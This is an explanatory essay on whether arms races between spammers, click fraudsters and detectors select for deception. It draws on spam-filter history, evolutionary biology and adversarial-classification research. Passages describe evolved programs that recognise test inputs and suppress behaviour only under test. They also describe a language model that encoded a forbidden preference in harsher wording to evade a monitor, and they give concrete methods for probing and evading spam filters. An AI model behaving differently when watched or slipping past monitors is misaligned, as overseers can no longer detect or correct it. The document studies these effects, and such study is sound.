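# Do commercial contests between evaders and detectors select for deceptive AI?

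## The question and what "selects for" means

Spam is bulk messaging that its recipients did not ask for. Advertising fraud is the sale of views and clicks that no interested person made. Mail providers run filters against spam, and advertisers run detectors against fraud. For some thirty years, the people on each side have changed their methods in response to the other. An old guess is that these contests favour disguise, because whatever a detector can recognise disappears and what remains looks more and more like genuine messages, views and clicks.

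Programmers made that guess early. On 19 September 2002, John Draper posted a warning from an unnamed friend to the mailing list of SpamBayes, a volunteer project to write a spam filter that learns from examples (*Spamvolution*, 2002). If such filters became popular, the friend wrote, "Only the spams which taste like ham will survive". ("Ham" is the programmers' word for wanted mail.) Spammers would adapt until their messages read like ordinary letters. Guido van Rossum (2002), the creator of the Python programming language, replied in the same thread the next day that he would welcome spam that read more like plain mail, that this was an arms race, and that the programmer Paul Graham had predicted it too. A month earlier, on another list, Lawrence (2002) had remarked in *Anti-spam "killer app"?* that a learning filter only moves the challenge to writing spam that looks more like real messages.

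All of them were talking about text. Nobody in the exchange made the further claim that the software behind the text also becomes deceptive.

### How a spam filter and a fraud detector work

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a filter that starts from two piles of mail, one of spam and one of wanted messages, with about 4,000 in each. The filter counts how often every word occurs in each pile. When a new message arrives, it takes the fifteen words that most strongly indicate either spam or wanted mail, combines them into a probability that the message is spam, and junks the message if the probability is above 0.9. When the user corrects a mistake, the counts change. On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and junked nothing he wanted. Some of the words it relied on were ones he would never have picked, such as the code for bright red text, which was as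 good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

Large providers do the same thing with more data. The filter researchers Heckerman and Cormack wrote in *Communications of the ACM* in about 2007 that Microsoft trained its early filter on mail that 20 users had sorted by hand, then left it unchanged for many months. By the time they wrote, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message.

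The provider pays for all this, and recipients lose time. Sending costs the spammer almost nothing, so Graham could put the response rate at 15 per million at most and still call spammers businessmen. But a message in the junk folder seldom sells anything, so the spammer has a reason to change it. He can also find out cheaply what works. Heckerman and Cormack describe spammers who open accounts at a big provider and send themselves test messages until they understand how to beat the filter.

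The provider cannot simply respond by tightening the filter. Brunton, in *Spam* (2013), a history of the trade, says refiling a missed spam takes about four seconds, while a job offer lost to the filter may matter a great deal. Filters therefore let doubtful messages through, and spammers exploit this. Providers retrain their filters often and don't disclose how. Ferrara (2019), in *The History of Digital Spam*, suspects that much of the best detection work is secret, partly for commercial advantage and partly because publishing a method helps spammers evade it.

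An ad-fraud detector judges visits instead of messages. An advertiser pays when a web page shows its advertisement or when someone clicks on it, and the page's owner gets part of the money. An owner can therefore earn money without an audience by running software that loads the page and clicks on the advertisement. The detector scores each visit on signs such as the network address (a home connection or a rented server), whether the browser's description of itself fits its behaviour, and the timing of clicks and cursor movements. If the score is bad enough, the advertiser refuses to pay or the advertising exchange drops the site, so the fraudster earns only on the visits that pass. Advertisers and exchanges pay for the checking, often through specialist firms, because otherwise they would pay for views that nobody had.

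Spam has to get past a filter and then persuade a person to buy, so a spammer who imitates ordinary mail too well has no room left for the sales pitch. Click fraudsters don't have this problem because a fake visit only has to get past the detector.

### Terms

From here on, a *detector* is any filter, classifier, audit or test that separates wanted from unwanted behaviour.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
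|---|---|---|
| Selection | A process that keeps or copies some variants more than others because they do better under some test | A baker repeats the recipes that sell out and drops the rest |
| Unit of selection | The thing kept or discarded | The recipe, if the baker changes the menu; the bakery, if the landlord evicts shops that miss the rent |
| Evasion | Changing an input or a behaviour so that a detector does not flag it | A customer splits a large cash deposit into small ones that the bank does not report |
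| Concealment | Evasion by removing or hiding the signs a detector looks for | A teenager airs the room after smoking |
| Mimicry | Evasion by copying the signs of legitimate mail, users or traffic | A gatecrasher carries a tray like a waiter |
| Deception | Causing a false belief in another party because the false belief is useful | A car dealer winds back the mileage |
| Conditional behaviour | Acting harmlessly when a test is suspected and otherwise when it is not | A driver slows down for the speed camera and speeds up after it |

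Selection in this sense includes deliberate choice and does not require random mutation. A spammer who sees which messages worked and resends them is selecting, much as a pigeon breeder does.

Two opponents can also keep adapting without either gaining a lasting advantage, a pattern biologists call *Red Queen dynamics*. An arms race can *escalate*, with traits growing steadily more extreme, or *cycle*, with old tactics returning once defences against them lapse. Heckerman and Cormack could not tell whether spam was escalating or cycling. Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail a few weeks old, which shows that spam kept changing. Yet when Cormack's public trials ran old and new filters on old and new mail, the age of the mail made no material difference to the results.

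### A disguised message and the program that sent it

It is surprisingly hard to tell whether a message is disguised at all. In the *Spamvolution* thread, Peters (2002), one of the SpamBayes developers, asked about a short note in the project's spam pile that his filter kept letting through, in which "Susan" thanked "Tim" for a talk that day and promised a proposal by the next. It looked like ordinary mail to Peters too. It may have been clever spam, or it may have been real mail that somebody had put in the wrong pile, which is how Cazabon (2002), also in *Spamvolution*, had just explained another stubborn case, a note about a prize dog on national television. Graham had a spam that got through by luck, because it contained the names of programming languages he used and the name of a friend.

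Even if the disguise is real, the mailing program only sends the text it is given to a list of addresses, and it would send an undisguised version in the same way. The person who chose the text is the one who hoped to mislead the filter or the reader. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) compares such cases to a person reading a misleading script aloud, who may deceive the listener even though the strategy came from the script.

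Shkolnikov's other example also removes the author's cunning. One coin flip decides whether a system trades on inside information, and a second decides whether it admits the trade. A quarter of the time the system trades and does not admit it, and a transcript of that run looks like a lie. But the mechanism did not select the false report for its effect on anyone. To show that a mechanism is deceptive, an experimenter would have to vary the gain from misleading the recipient and see whether the preference for the false answer changes with it.

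Some definitions of deception are less demanding. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A later survey with the same short title, *AI Deception* (2025), draws on the study of animal signals and defines it as inducing false beliefs that benefit the system. Both definitions suit an assessment of harm, but they group many simple cases with a few complicated ones.

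*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) separates these by what the behaviour responds to. A stick insect is always misleading and cannot stop. An opossum plays dead by reflex when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what she thinks her opponent will conclude, and would play differently against a different opponent. The false belief is useful in all three cases, but its usefulness explains the behaviour in different ways. The insect and the opossum mislead because doing so helped their ancestors survive. The poker player bluffs because she works out during the game that it would help her. With ordinary spam, the spammer chooses the words because the false belief is useful, and the mailing program has no part in that choice.

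Selection can nonetheless produce conditional behaviour in a program when nobody wants it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes one from Ofria, who wanted to stop populations of small self-copying programs from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then began to climb. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the programs had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying themselves when they received them.

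He changed the test inputs to match those of the normal environment. That helped, but some programs now performed the tasks that increased their speed at random, say half the time, so half of them passed the test and then copied themselves faster than the rest. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This behaviour is at the opossum's level at most on Smith and colleagues' scale, since a program can respond to familiar inputs without any concept of an examiner. But unlike spam's disguises, which don't belong to the mailer, the behaviour belonged to the programs themselves, because the test kept or deleted the programs.

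### Four things a contest can select

The *template* is the text or pattern that a spammer sends. When selection acts on templates, a wording or trick appears, spreads and vanishes while the software behind it stays the same. For example, Heckerman and Cormack report that 5% of spam sent to Hotmail in 2003 spelled letters as numeric codes, which a browser turns back into letters. Filter makers learned to spot the codes, and by 2004 none of the spam used them. Over the same period, the share of spam that broke up words with invisible tags rose from 7% to 15%, because this trick had many forms and some were hard to detect.

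Spam templates do not always change in the way that filtering favors, though. In American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (2007), Brian Hayes collected 113 spellings of "Viagra" and counted them in 88,324 spams from three years of his own mail. Senders typically used a spelling for a few months and then stopped using it for a while. The plain spellings, which any filter should catch, were by far the most common.

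The *program* is the software that sends the mail or makes the clicks. A change in it would appear as new abilities that persist from one campaign to the next, such as redrawing an image for every recipient, or checking a test account and switching tactics when messages stop arriving. Usually a person writes the new version and customers drop the old one. In Ofria's experiment, the programs varied and copied themselves, which commercial bots ordinarily do not do.

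When the unit of selection is the *business*, some operations close and others grow, and the software may not change. Graham expected filters to ruin the more law-abiding spammers first, because the legal boilerplate in their messages was easy to recognise. Brunton's history describes the trade passing to a new class of criminals. Heckerman and Cormack report that spammers rarely broke into computers themselves and instead rented compromised ones from specialists, in one case for $3 per machine per month.

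A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to an input. If selection has reached the weights, the model behaves differently even with the same prompt and surrounding software. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes images, a second tries to tell them from real ones, and training adjusts the first until its images pass as real. Smith and colleagues also discuss a language model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decision. The data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The trained model described applicants from disfavoured countries in harsher language, which conveyed the preference without triggering the monitor. Smith and colleagues suspect that this was a learned reflex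 rather than a plan, but in either case the monitor had influenced the weights.

This matters for frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time. A spammer who rents one and saves the prompt that got past the filter has selected a prompt template. The model's weights don't change unless a developer trains on the outcome.

One observation can fit several of these levels. If more of this month's spam reads like ordinary mail, spammers may have rewritten their templates, someone may have sold them better mailing software, or the clumsier firms may have gone out of business.

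### Three answers to test

One answer is that contests between evaders and detectors generally produce deceptive systems. A detector removes the systems it can recognise, so a larger share of those left are ones it can't, whether or not anyone intends this. Ofria was trying to prevent faster replication, but his test selected for programs that played dead.

A narrower answer is that they do so only when disguise takes fewer resources than other ways of winning, the disguised thing still does its job, and the result feeds back into the system that would become deceptive. Peters (2002) raised the second condition in *To think like a spammer* when he invited a colleague to write spam that would fool the filter and reminded him that it must still interest someone enough to more than repay its costs. These conditions would explain why a similar pressure changed the programs themselves in Ofria's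 experiment but only the wording at Hotmail.

On the sceptical view, these contests produce simple tricks and better-organised criminals, and are little evidence about AI models. Peters (2003), in *More "spam of the future" lately?*, wrote that a spammer who thinks his goal is evading filters will not stay in business long, because his real goal is to sell. Renting a machine or using a new address may help him sell more than writing a cleverer program would, and none of these changes the weights of a model that someone else trains for other purposes.

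## What evolutionary biology says about arms races and mimicry

The idea that detectors favour disguise by removing whatever they recognise is an argument from natural selection. Biologists have spent decades working out when such arguments hold for predators and prey, or for parasites and hosts. They have found that some contests produce better and better disguise, while others stop early, cycle, or reward a disguise only while it is rare.

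### The Red Queen

The name "Red Queen" comes from a 1973 paper on extinction by the American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen. According to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2017), he wanted to show that a group of organisms becomes more likely to die out as it gets older, but found that it doesn't. *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010), a blog post that quotes Van Valen's paper at length, describes its six and a half pages of graphs. Each shows, on a logarithmic scale, how many members of a group such as the trilobites lasted to a given age, and most of the lines are nearly straight.

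A straight line on such a graph means that the risk of extinction stays constant. *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (Van Valen, 1979) shows that the share of lineages surviving to age *x* is then e^(−*ax*), where *a* is the extinction rate. If *a* is 0.1 per million years, half of the remaining lineages disappear about every 7 million years. A lineage that has lasted 50 million years can expect to last another 10 million, the same as a new one.

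Van Valen's explanation was that much of a species' environment consists of other species, which keep evolving too. When one species does better, others that depend on the same resources do worse, and on average the gains and losses cancel. This explanation does not involve deception. The Red Queen image comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Queen tells Alice she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. If the claim carried over to spam, a firm that had evaded filters for ten years would be as likely to fail next year as one that started last month.

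The fossil evidence for a constant extinction risk is mixed. Van Valen warned in 1979 that a roughly straight line can hide groups whose extinction rates differ by up to about threefold. In *Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays*, Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues (2025) found that over the past 145 million years young shark and ray species were more at risk, especially those less than 4 million years old. They cite similar results for ammonoids but the opposite for trilobites, whose older species were more vulnerable.

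Biologists have dropped the law but kept a looser idea. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes how each adaptation in one species meets a counter-adaptation in another, so both must keep changing and neither gains on average. Brockhurst and colleagues expect this more from parasites and hosts than from competitors for the same resource. Selection is about equally strong on parasites and hosts, while competitors tend to become different from each other and so compete less. By this reasoning, a spammer is more likely to be in a lasting race with a filter than with another spammer.

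### Unequal stakes

Dawkins and Krebs (1979) observe in *Arms races between and within species* that an adaptation in one lineage changes the selection pressure on another. If the second lineage responds and so changes the pressure on the first, runaway escalation may follow. Some arms races are symmetric, as when rival males fight with the same weapons. Others are asymmetric, and Dawkins and Krebs give the example of brood parasites such as cuckoos, which lay eggs in other birds' nests, and the birds that raise the chicks.

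Selection can be stronger on one side of an arms race than on the other. Dawkins and Krebs illustrate this *life-dinner principle* with a fable from Aesop in which a rabbit outruns a fox. A rabbit that loses the race dies, while a fox that loses misses one meal and can still breed. Being slow therefore reduces a rabbit's number of descendants more than a fox's, so rabbits may pull ahead over the generations.

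In spam, how unequal the stakes are depends on the size of the defeat. When a filter stops one message, the spammer loses almost nothing, and when it misses one, the recipient loses a few seconds. But if the filter learns to recognise a whole campaign, the spammer may lose all the income from it, while a provider that misses a campaign only annoys its customers somewhat. Frozen Evolution, a website on evolutionary theory, describes a similar imbalance between parasites and hosts, in which a defeated parasite generally dies but a defeated host only loses some fitness. By that comparison, spammers are under more pressure to change than filter makers are.

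But the principle began as an informal argument, and when McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024) modelled it mathematically in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, the outcomes did not always follow it. They contrast it with the rare-enemy principle, by which prey that seldom meet a predator are under little pressure to evolve a defence against it, however deadly it is. A trick that only one small spammer uses puts similarly little pressure on a large provider to defend against it.

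Arms races can also end in a stable balance or in the extinction of one side, according to Brockhurst and colleagues. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (2014) reviews early laboratory experiments in which races between *E. coli* and phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, ended quickly. They lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles, where in one cycle the bacteria evolve resistance and the phages then overcome it. The races stopped when a bacterium appeared, typically with an altered surface, that the phages could not evolve to infect.

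A parasite can also leave the arms race by moving to another host. Brockhurst and colleagues expect a parasite to lose any given host eventually, so the lineages that last are those that can still switch. Similarly, a spammer can survive without disguising anything by giving up on one email provider and writing to the customers of another whose filter is weaker.

### Whether old tactics come back

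When an arms race continues, whether old tactics can work again depends on whether it escalates or cycles. In escalation, each side gains by outdoing the other on the same scale. Some newts, for instance, carry a strong poison, and the garter snakes that eat them have evolved resistance to it. Defences accumulate, so an old tactic never works again. *Phage therapy for Klebsiella pneumoniae* (2025) describes this pattern in bacteria and phages, where the evolved bacteria still resist the ancestral phages.

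Cycling comes from *negative frequency-dependent selection*, in which a variant does better the rarer it is. *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* (2020) explains how this works in hosts and parasites. Parasites adapt to the most common type of host because it is the largest resource. A rare type escapes them and multiplies. Once it is common, parasites that can infect it spread and reduce its numbers. Meanwhile the parasites have become less adapted to the earlier type, so it can recover, just as an old tactic works again when the defence against it has lapsed.

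In this scheme, the filter corresponds to the parasite and the spam to the host. The filter has to match the spam to catch it, and spam does best when it is of a type the filter has rarely seen.

Biologists can distinguish escalation from cycling by testing each side against opponents from the past. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (2015) reports such a test on bacteria and phages from horse-chestnut leaves. The phages were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and less likely to infect bacteria from four months earlier, which suggests cycling. Laboratory populations more often show escalation.

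How much a defence harms the defender seems to decide whether an arms race escalates or cycles. In experiments that Brockhurst and colleagues describe, the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolved to resist a wider range of phages, while one of its phages evolved to infect a wider range of bacteria. As resistance became more harmful to the bacteria, the escalation stopped and types replaced one another instead. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance does more harm, the same pair cycled from the start. A mail filter's old rules also do harm, mainly by junking wanted mail. If a provider drops a rule for that reason, the trick it caught can return.

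Brockhurst and colleagues call the third course a chase. Where organisms can differ in many ways at once, the victims keep evolving new forms and the exploiters keep following them, as crossbills' beaks follow the shape of pine cones. Spam can change in the same way because there are so many ways to word an offer. Constant novelty in spam is therefore poor evidence of growing sophistication, since spammers may only be switching between equally sophisticated forms.

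### Why mimicry limits itself

In *Batesian mimicry*, a harmless species copies the warning signs of a harmful one. Many hoverflies have a wasp's yellow and black stripes but no sting. The stripes protect hoverflies only because birds have reason to avoid wasps, so the protection depends on what share of striped insects are wasps.

Suppose a bird gains 1 unit from eating a hoverfly, loses 4 from attacking a wasp, and cannot tell them apart. If *m* is the share of hoverflies among striped insects, the bird gains an average of *m* − 4(1 − *m*) = 5*m* − 4 units per attack.

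| Share of hoverflies among striped insects | Average result of an attack | Bird's best response |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.5 | Avoid stripes |
| 70% | −0.5 | Avoid stripes |
| 80% | 0 | Indifferent |
| 90% | +0.5 | Attack stripes |

When hoverflies make up more than 80 per cent of the striped insects, stripes harm them by making them easy for birds to see. Plainer hoverflies then leave more offspring, the share of striped ones falls, and the stripes begin to protect again. A more harmful wasp can support more mimics. If attacking a wasp harms the bird nine times as much as eating a hoverfly benefits it, the stripes protect hoverflies until they reach 90 per cent. Real birds learn from experience and make mistakes, so the protection would fade gradually instead of ending at a threshold.

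The same arithmetic applies to a filter. Graham's threshold of 0.9 makes sense if losing one wanted message is as bad as receiving nine spams. Suppose spammers imitate delivery notices so well that the filter cannot tell them from real ones. The filter should let all the notices through as long as more than a tenth are genuine, and junk them all once the genuine share falls below that. A disguise therefore lasts longest when few spammers use it and when it copies mail that recipients would hate to lose. But spammers share the disguise and compete with each other, so none of them has much reason to use it sparingly for the others' benefit.

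This limit applies only while the detector cannot tell the copy from the original. If birds could see some small difference between the two insects, even a rare hoverfly would need to look more like the wasp. Mimicry escalates in that case, and how far it goes depends on how much a closer resemblance reduces the hoverfly's survival or reproduction in other ways.

### When honest signals last

If everyone could fake a signal without losing anything, receivers would have little reason to heed it. A signal can stay honest if cheats lose more by sending it than honest senders do. Suppose any sender gains 10 from being believed, but an honest sender loses 2 by signalling and a cheat loses 15. Only honest senders will use the signal. The difference matters because if everyone lost 2, cheats would signal too, and if everyone lost 15, nobody would.

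A uniform charge can still deter cheats if they gain less from each signal than honest signalers do. A price of one cent per email would barely matter to someone writing to a friend. A spammer who gets 15 replies per million messages, Graham's upper estimate, would pay $10,000 per million messages, or about $670 per reply.

Reliable checking is the other safeguard. A cheat who gains 10 when he succeeds and loses 90 when caught will stop if receivers catch more than one attempt in ten. If he loses only 1, because he can open another account, they must catch more than 90 per cent. When identities are easy to replace, moderately good detectors are almost useless as a deterrent, although they still block individual messages. The check must also cover behaviour outside the test. Ofria's first test of his self-copying programs failed because the programs could recognise its inputs.

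### Robots that went dark near food

*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) describes an experiment in which concealment evolved in robots that started without it. The robots were computer simulations of real machines with two tracks, a camera and a ring of blue lights. They moved in groups of ten around a three-metre square arena that held a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving up to them. For each unit of time, a robot gained a point if it was near the food and lost a point if it was near the poison. At most eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away.

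A small neural network with 33 weights controlled each robot's tracks and its blue light. Each population had 1,000 robots in 100 groups. After each generation, the program kept the 200 robots with the highest scores, recombined and mutated their weights, and assigned the offspring to new groups at random so that group members were not close kin. Mitri and colleagues ran this for 500 generations in 20 separate populations.

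In a first experiment the robots had to flash at random. Even random flashing revealed where the food was, because robots that found it stayed there and made the light brightest around it. Other robots evolved to drive towards blue light. In the second experiment the flashing could evolve as well. To measure how much the light revealed, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked them by brightness and recorded how often the food lay in each. The score is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if brightness always predicts where it is.

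The score climbed to 0.12 by generation 16, as the robots got better at finding food, and then fell steeply until about generation 46. The robots had evolved to flash less, especially near the food, where 61.5% of them never flashed in the last ten generations. Flashing used no energy, so its only disadvantage was that it attracted competitors.

But the information never fell to zero. About 11% of the robots still flashed more than half the time near food, and robots on average remained slightly attracted to blue light. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to feedback. As the light reveals less, robots respond to it less, so a robot that flashes beside the food attracts fewer rivals and loses less. Eventually selection against flashing is so weak that mutations produce new flashers as fast as selection removes them. Attraction to the light did correlate with selection against flashing, but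 the correlation was modest and reached significance in 11 of the 20 populations.

They also cut the mutation rate a hundredfold from generation 250 onward. Flashing near food fell by a third, yet the light revealed about as much about the food's location as before. With fewer harmful mutations, more robots found the food, and their greater number made up for each one flashing less. Robots have to be near food to feed, so their positions reveal something about where it is even when they rarely flash.

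The robots in this experiment concealed information by going quiet, although retellings of such experiments sometimes say the robots learned to lie. Nothing in the design required them to represent what another robot believed. On Smith and colleagues' scale, the behaviour is closer to the opossum's reflex than to the poker player's bluff. It was still a property of the controllers themselves, because selection acted directly on their weights.

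### From animals to software

The robots met the conditions under which the theory predicts concealment. Other robots used a light in a way that harmed the robot showing it, turning the light off had no disadvantage, and robots that did so passed on the weights that produced this behavior. They were competing with unrelated robots and had no other way to avoid the harm, since they could control only their movement and their light. Mimicry also requires a genuine signal that the receiver would do worse by ignoring.

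Spam clearly meets the first condition, because filters use the signs of spam to block it. It often fails the others. Disguise can spoil the sales pitch, spammers can respond to filters in other ways, and after a success they usually copy the message. Programs themselves compete and get copied mainly in experiments, such as those with Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other.

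Human designers also change the course of the race. Evolution had to improve the robots by small random changes, each useful or at least harmless when it appeared. A spammer can test a message before sending it, copy a trick from a stranger, or rewrite everything at once. He can also keep an old template on a disk for ten years at no cost, so an old tactic can return more easily than a gene that has died out. A provider can store its old rules just as cheaply, so the burden that pushed the bacteria from escalation into cycling may be much smaller for a filter.

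People who design detectors can change which signals count, whereas birds cannot make wasps carry a second mark that hoverflies are unable to copy. For example, a mail provider can ask legitimate senders to sign their messages cryptographically. A spammer who copies the wording of a bank's letter perfectly still cannot sign it as the bank without the bank's key.

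## Models of filter and evader, and attacks on real classifiers

Graham's filter scores words separately and combines the scores, so a spammer who knows the word counts can calculate how much disguise a message needs. Programmers call this type of filter *naive Bayes*, after Bayes's theorem for combining evidence. It is naive because it treats words as independent, although "credit" and "card" tend to occur together.

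The evidence from each word is a ratio. A ratio of 100 means the word is a hundred times as common in spam as in wanted mail, and a ratio of 1/3 means it is three times as common in wanted mail. If half of all incoming mail is spam, multiplying the ratios of the words in a message gives the odds that the message is spam. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

score = ln(ratio of first word) + ln(ratio of second word) + …

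The cut-off of 0.9 that Graham chose means odds of 9 to 1, so the threshold is ln 9 = 2.20.

Suppose a message contains two spam words, with ratios of 100 and 4, and its other words are neutral. Its score is ln 400 = 5.99, far above the threshold. The spammer can add innocent words with a ratio of 1/3, and each one subtracts 1.10 from the score. Suppose also a batch of these messages earns $300 if it gets past the filter, and each innocent word costs either $40 or $90 to find and test.

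| Innocent words added | Score | Spam probability | Where the message goes | Profit at $40 a word | Profit at $90 a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.99 | 99.8% | Junk | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 4.89 | 99.3% | Junk | −$40 | −$90 |
| 2 | 3.79 | 97.8% | Junk | −$80 | −$180 |
| 3 | 2.70 | 93.7% | Junk | −$120 | −$270 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 83.2% | Inbox | +$140 | −$60 |

Disguising the message by adding four words is profitable for the spammer at $40 a word but not at $90, and the break-even price is $75. Adding one, two or three words is worse than adding none, because the filter still junks the message. Evolution by one small change at a time might therefore never reach four words, but a spammer who can calculate the payoff adds all four at once.

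The spammer could also drop the word with the ratio of 100, which would leave a score of ln 4 = 1.39 and get the message through immediately. Graham (2003) wrote in *So Far, So Good* that the only two ways past such a filter are to add innocent words or use fewer suspicious ones. The first is mimicry and the second is concealment.

A year after his first essay, Graham thought that misspelling words to hide them from filters had failed completely. In his mail, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" had 0.9998, or odds of about 65 to 1 and 5,000 to 1. The gap was unusually large for him because he received a lot of real mail about spam. But a misspelling works only until the filter has processed a few examples of it, after which it is stronger evidence of spam than the original word.

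Graham expected rewriting the pitch in blander language to work better, if a spammer could manage it. It is hard to sell a mortgage without the word "mortgage", and each euphemism has to differ from those other mortgage spammers have already used. Language models can now do this rewriting. Graham wrote that it would take AI, whereas mailing software could insert random words or break up suspicious ones.

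### Filtering as a game

In practice the filter's designer moves too. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game between two players, whom they called Classifier and Adversary. Each player's payoff is an average over all messages:

Adversary's payoff = value of the filter's verdict − cost of changing the message

Classifier's payoff = value of the filter's verdict − cost of measuring the message

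Measuring takes almost no resources for email, though the expense would matter if the evidence came from, say, police surveillance. In the main experiments, the spammer gained 20 points for each spam delivered and lost 1 point for each word he added or replaced, so he could make about 20 changes to a message before losing points overall. The filter gained 1 point for a correct verdict and lost 1 for a missed spam. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for junking a wanted message, depending on the experiment. The two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, since the spammer gains nothing when the filter junks a wanted message.

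Dalvi and colleagues modeled the filter and the spammer as players who take turns. The filter first learns from mail that nobody has altered to evade it. Then the spammer makes his best reply to that filter, and the filter makes its best reply to him. Game theorists would normally look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on by changing alone. Dalvi and colleagues judged this hopeless for realistic filters, because there are far too many possible filters to compare and because real opponents don't play perfectly.

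The spammer's best reply is what Dalvi and colleagues call the *minimum cost camouflage*, the set of changes that brings the score below the threshold at the lowest total cost. If every word has the same cost, he starts by adding the words that lower the score most and stops as soon as the message passes. If the costs differ, he has to weigh how far each change lowers the score against its cost. If even the minimum cost camouflage costs more than 20 points, he sends the message unchanged.

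The filter's reply works backwards from this. Take the message with four added words and a score of 1.60. Remove any one of the four and the score rises to 2.70, above the threshold. A spammer who pays by the word would send exactly this message, because he has no reason to buy a fifth word. So the adjusted filter looks for all the original spams that a spammer would have turned into the message in front of it, and adds up their probabilities:

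P(message | spam, after tampering) = Σ P(original | spam)

The sum includes the message itself only if a spammer would have sent it as it stands. This also protects some wanted mail, because if a message looks like spam and a spammer could easily have disguised it, the lack of disguise is evidence that no spammer sent it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both players on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams that the list had received. With the lowest penalty for junking wanted mail, the filters missed these numbers of spams:

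| What the spammer does | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not applicable |
| Adds words, paying per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, and the adjusted filter recovered all of the lost detections. It also eliminated the ordinary filter's two false alarms. Substituting synonyms fooled the ordinary filter less often, but the adjusted filter recovered a smaller share of the lost detections, probably because synonyms replace the suspicious words, whereas adding words leaves them in the message.

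The adjusted filter has an unfair advantage in this test. It is built with exact knowledge of the spammer's strategy and how he weighs each possible change to a message, while the spammer does not know that the filter has changed. If he did, he could often beat it by adding one more word than necessary. With five innocent words, the message in the example would no longer be the minimal disguise for any spam message, so the adjusted filter would not count it as tampered spam.

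When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for more rounds, with the spammer adding words, the filter's average payoff kept switching between two values. The spammer would load his messages with the most innocent words, and the next filter, trained on those messages, would no longer treat the words as innocent. He then dropped them, so the filter after that saw them only in wanted mail and they became useful again. Biologists attribute this kind of cycling in genes to frequency-dependent selection. The cycling may depend on the experiment's setup, in which each new filter learned only from the last round's mail. A filter trained on earlier rounds as well might not repeat the cycle. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, by Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, found that real spammers did drop most tricks after filters began to catch them.

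### Good words against Hotmail's mail

A real spammer can't read the filter's word counts. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how well a spammer could evade a filter without them. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or wanted mail. One was naive Bayes, and the other was a *maximum entropy* filter, which also adds up one weight per word but adjusts all the weights together to separate spam from wanted mail as well as possible. They set both filters to junk 10% of wanted mail, which is a high rate, though some of that mail was really spam that users had mislabelled.

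The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to exploit because it relied more heavily on a few words. The feature it weighted most strongly toward legitimate mail supplied 63% of what a typical blocked spam needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. A designer who compared the two on ordinary test mail would have picked the maximum entropy filter, which was more exposed to this attack.

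Lowd and Meek first tried guessing which added words would get spam past a filter. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already been padding their messages with random words. Common English words worked, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them to get half of the blocked spam through. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in published collections of spam worked best. The spammer needed 112 of these against the naive Bayes filter and 149 against the maximum entropy filter.

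A spammer could do much better by opening an account and sending himself test messages. Lowd and Meek's method starts with one message that gets through and one that doesn't, and changes words until it has two messages that differ by a single word and fall on opposite sides of the filter's threshold. It then adds other words, one at a time, to the message that is barely blocked. If the message now gets through, the filter treats the added word as innocent. A quick search stops once it has found enough innocent words, while a thorough one looks for the strongest.

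| Method | Words needed against naive Bayes (test messages) | Words needed against maximum entropy (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Quick search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Thorough search | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how many accounts the filter protects. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million spams delivered, but think even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. So this kind of disguise should appear first at the biggest providers, and a small provider with an unusual filter may never face it.

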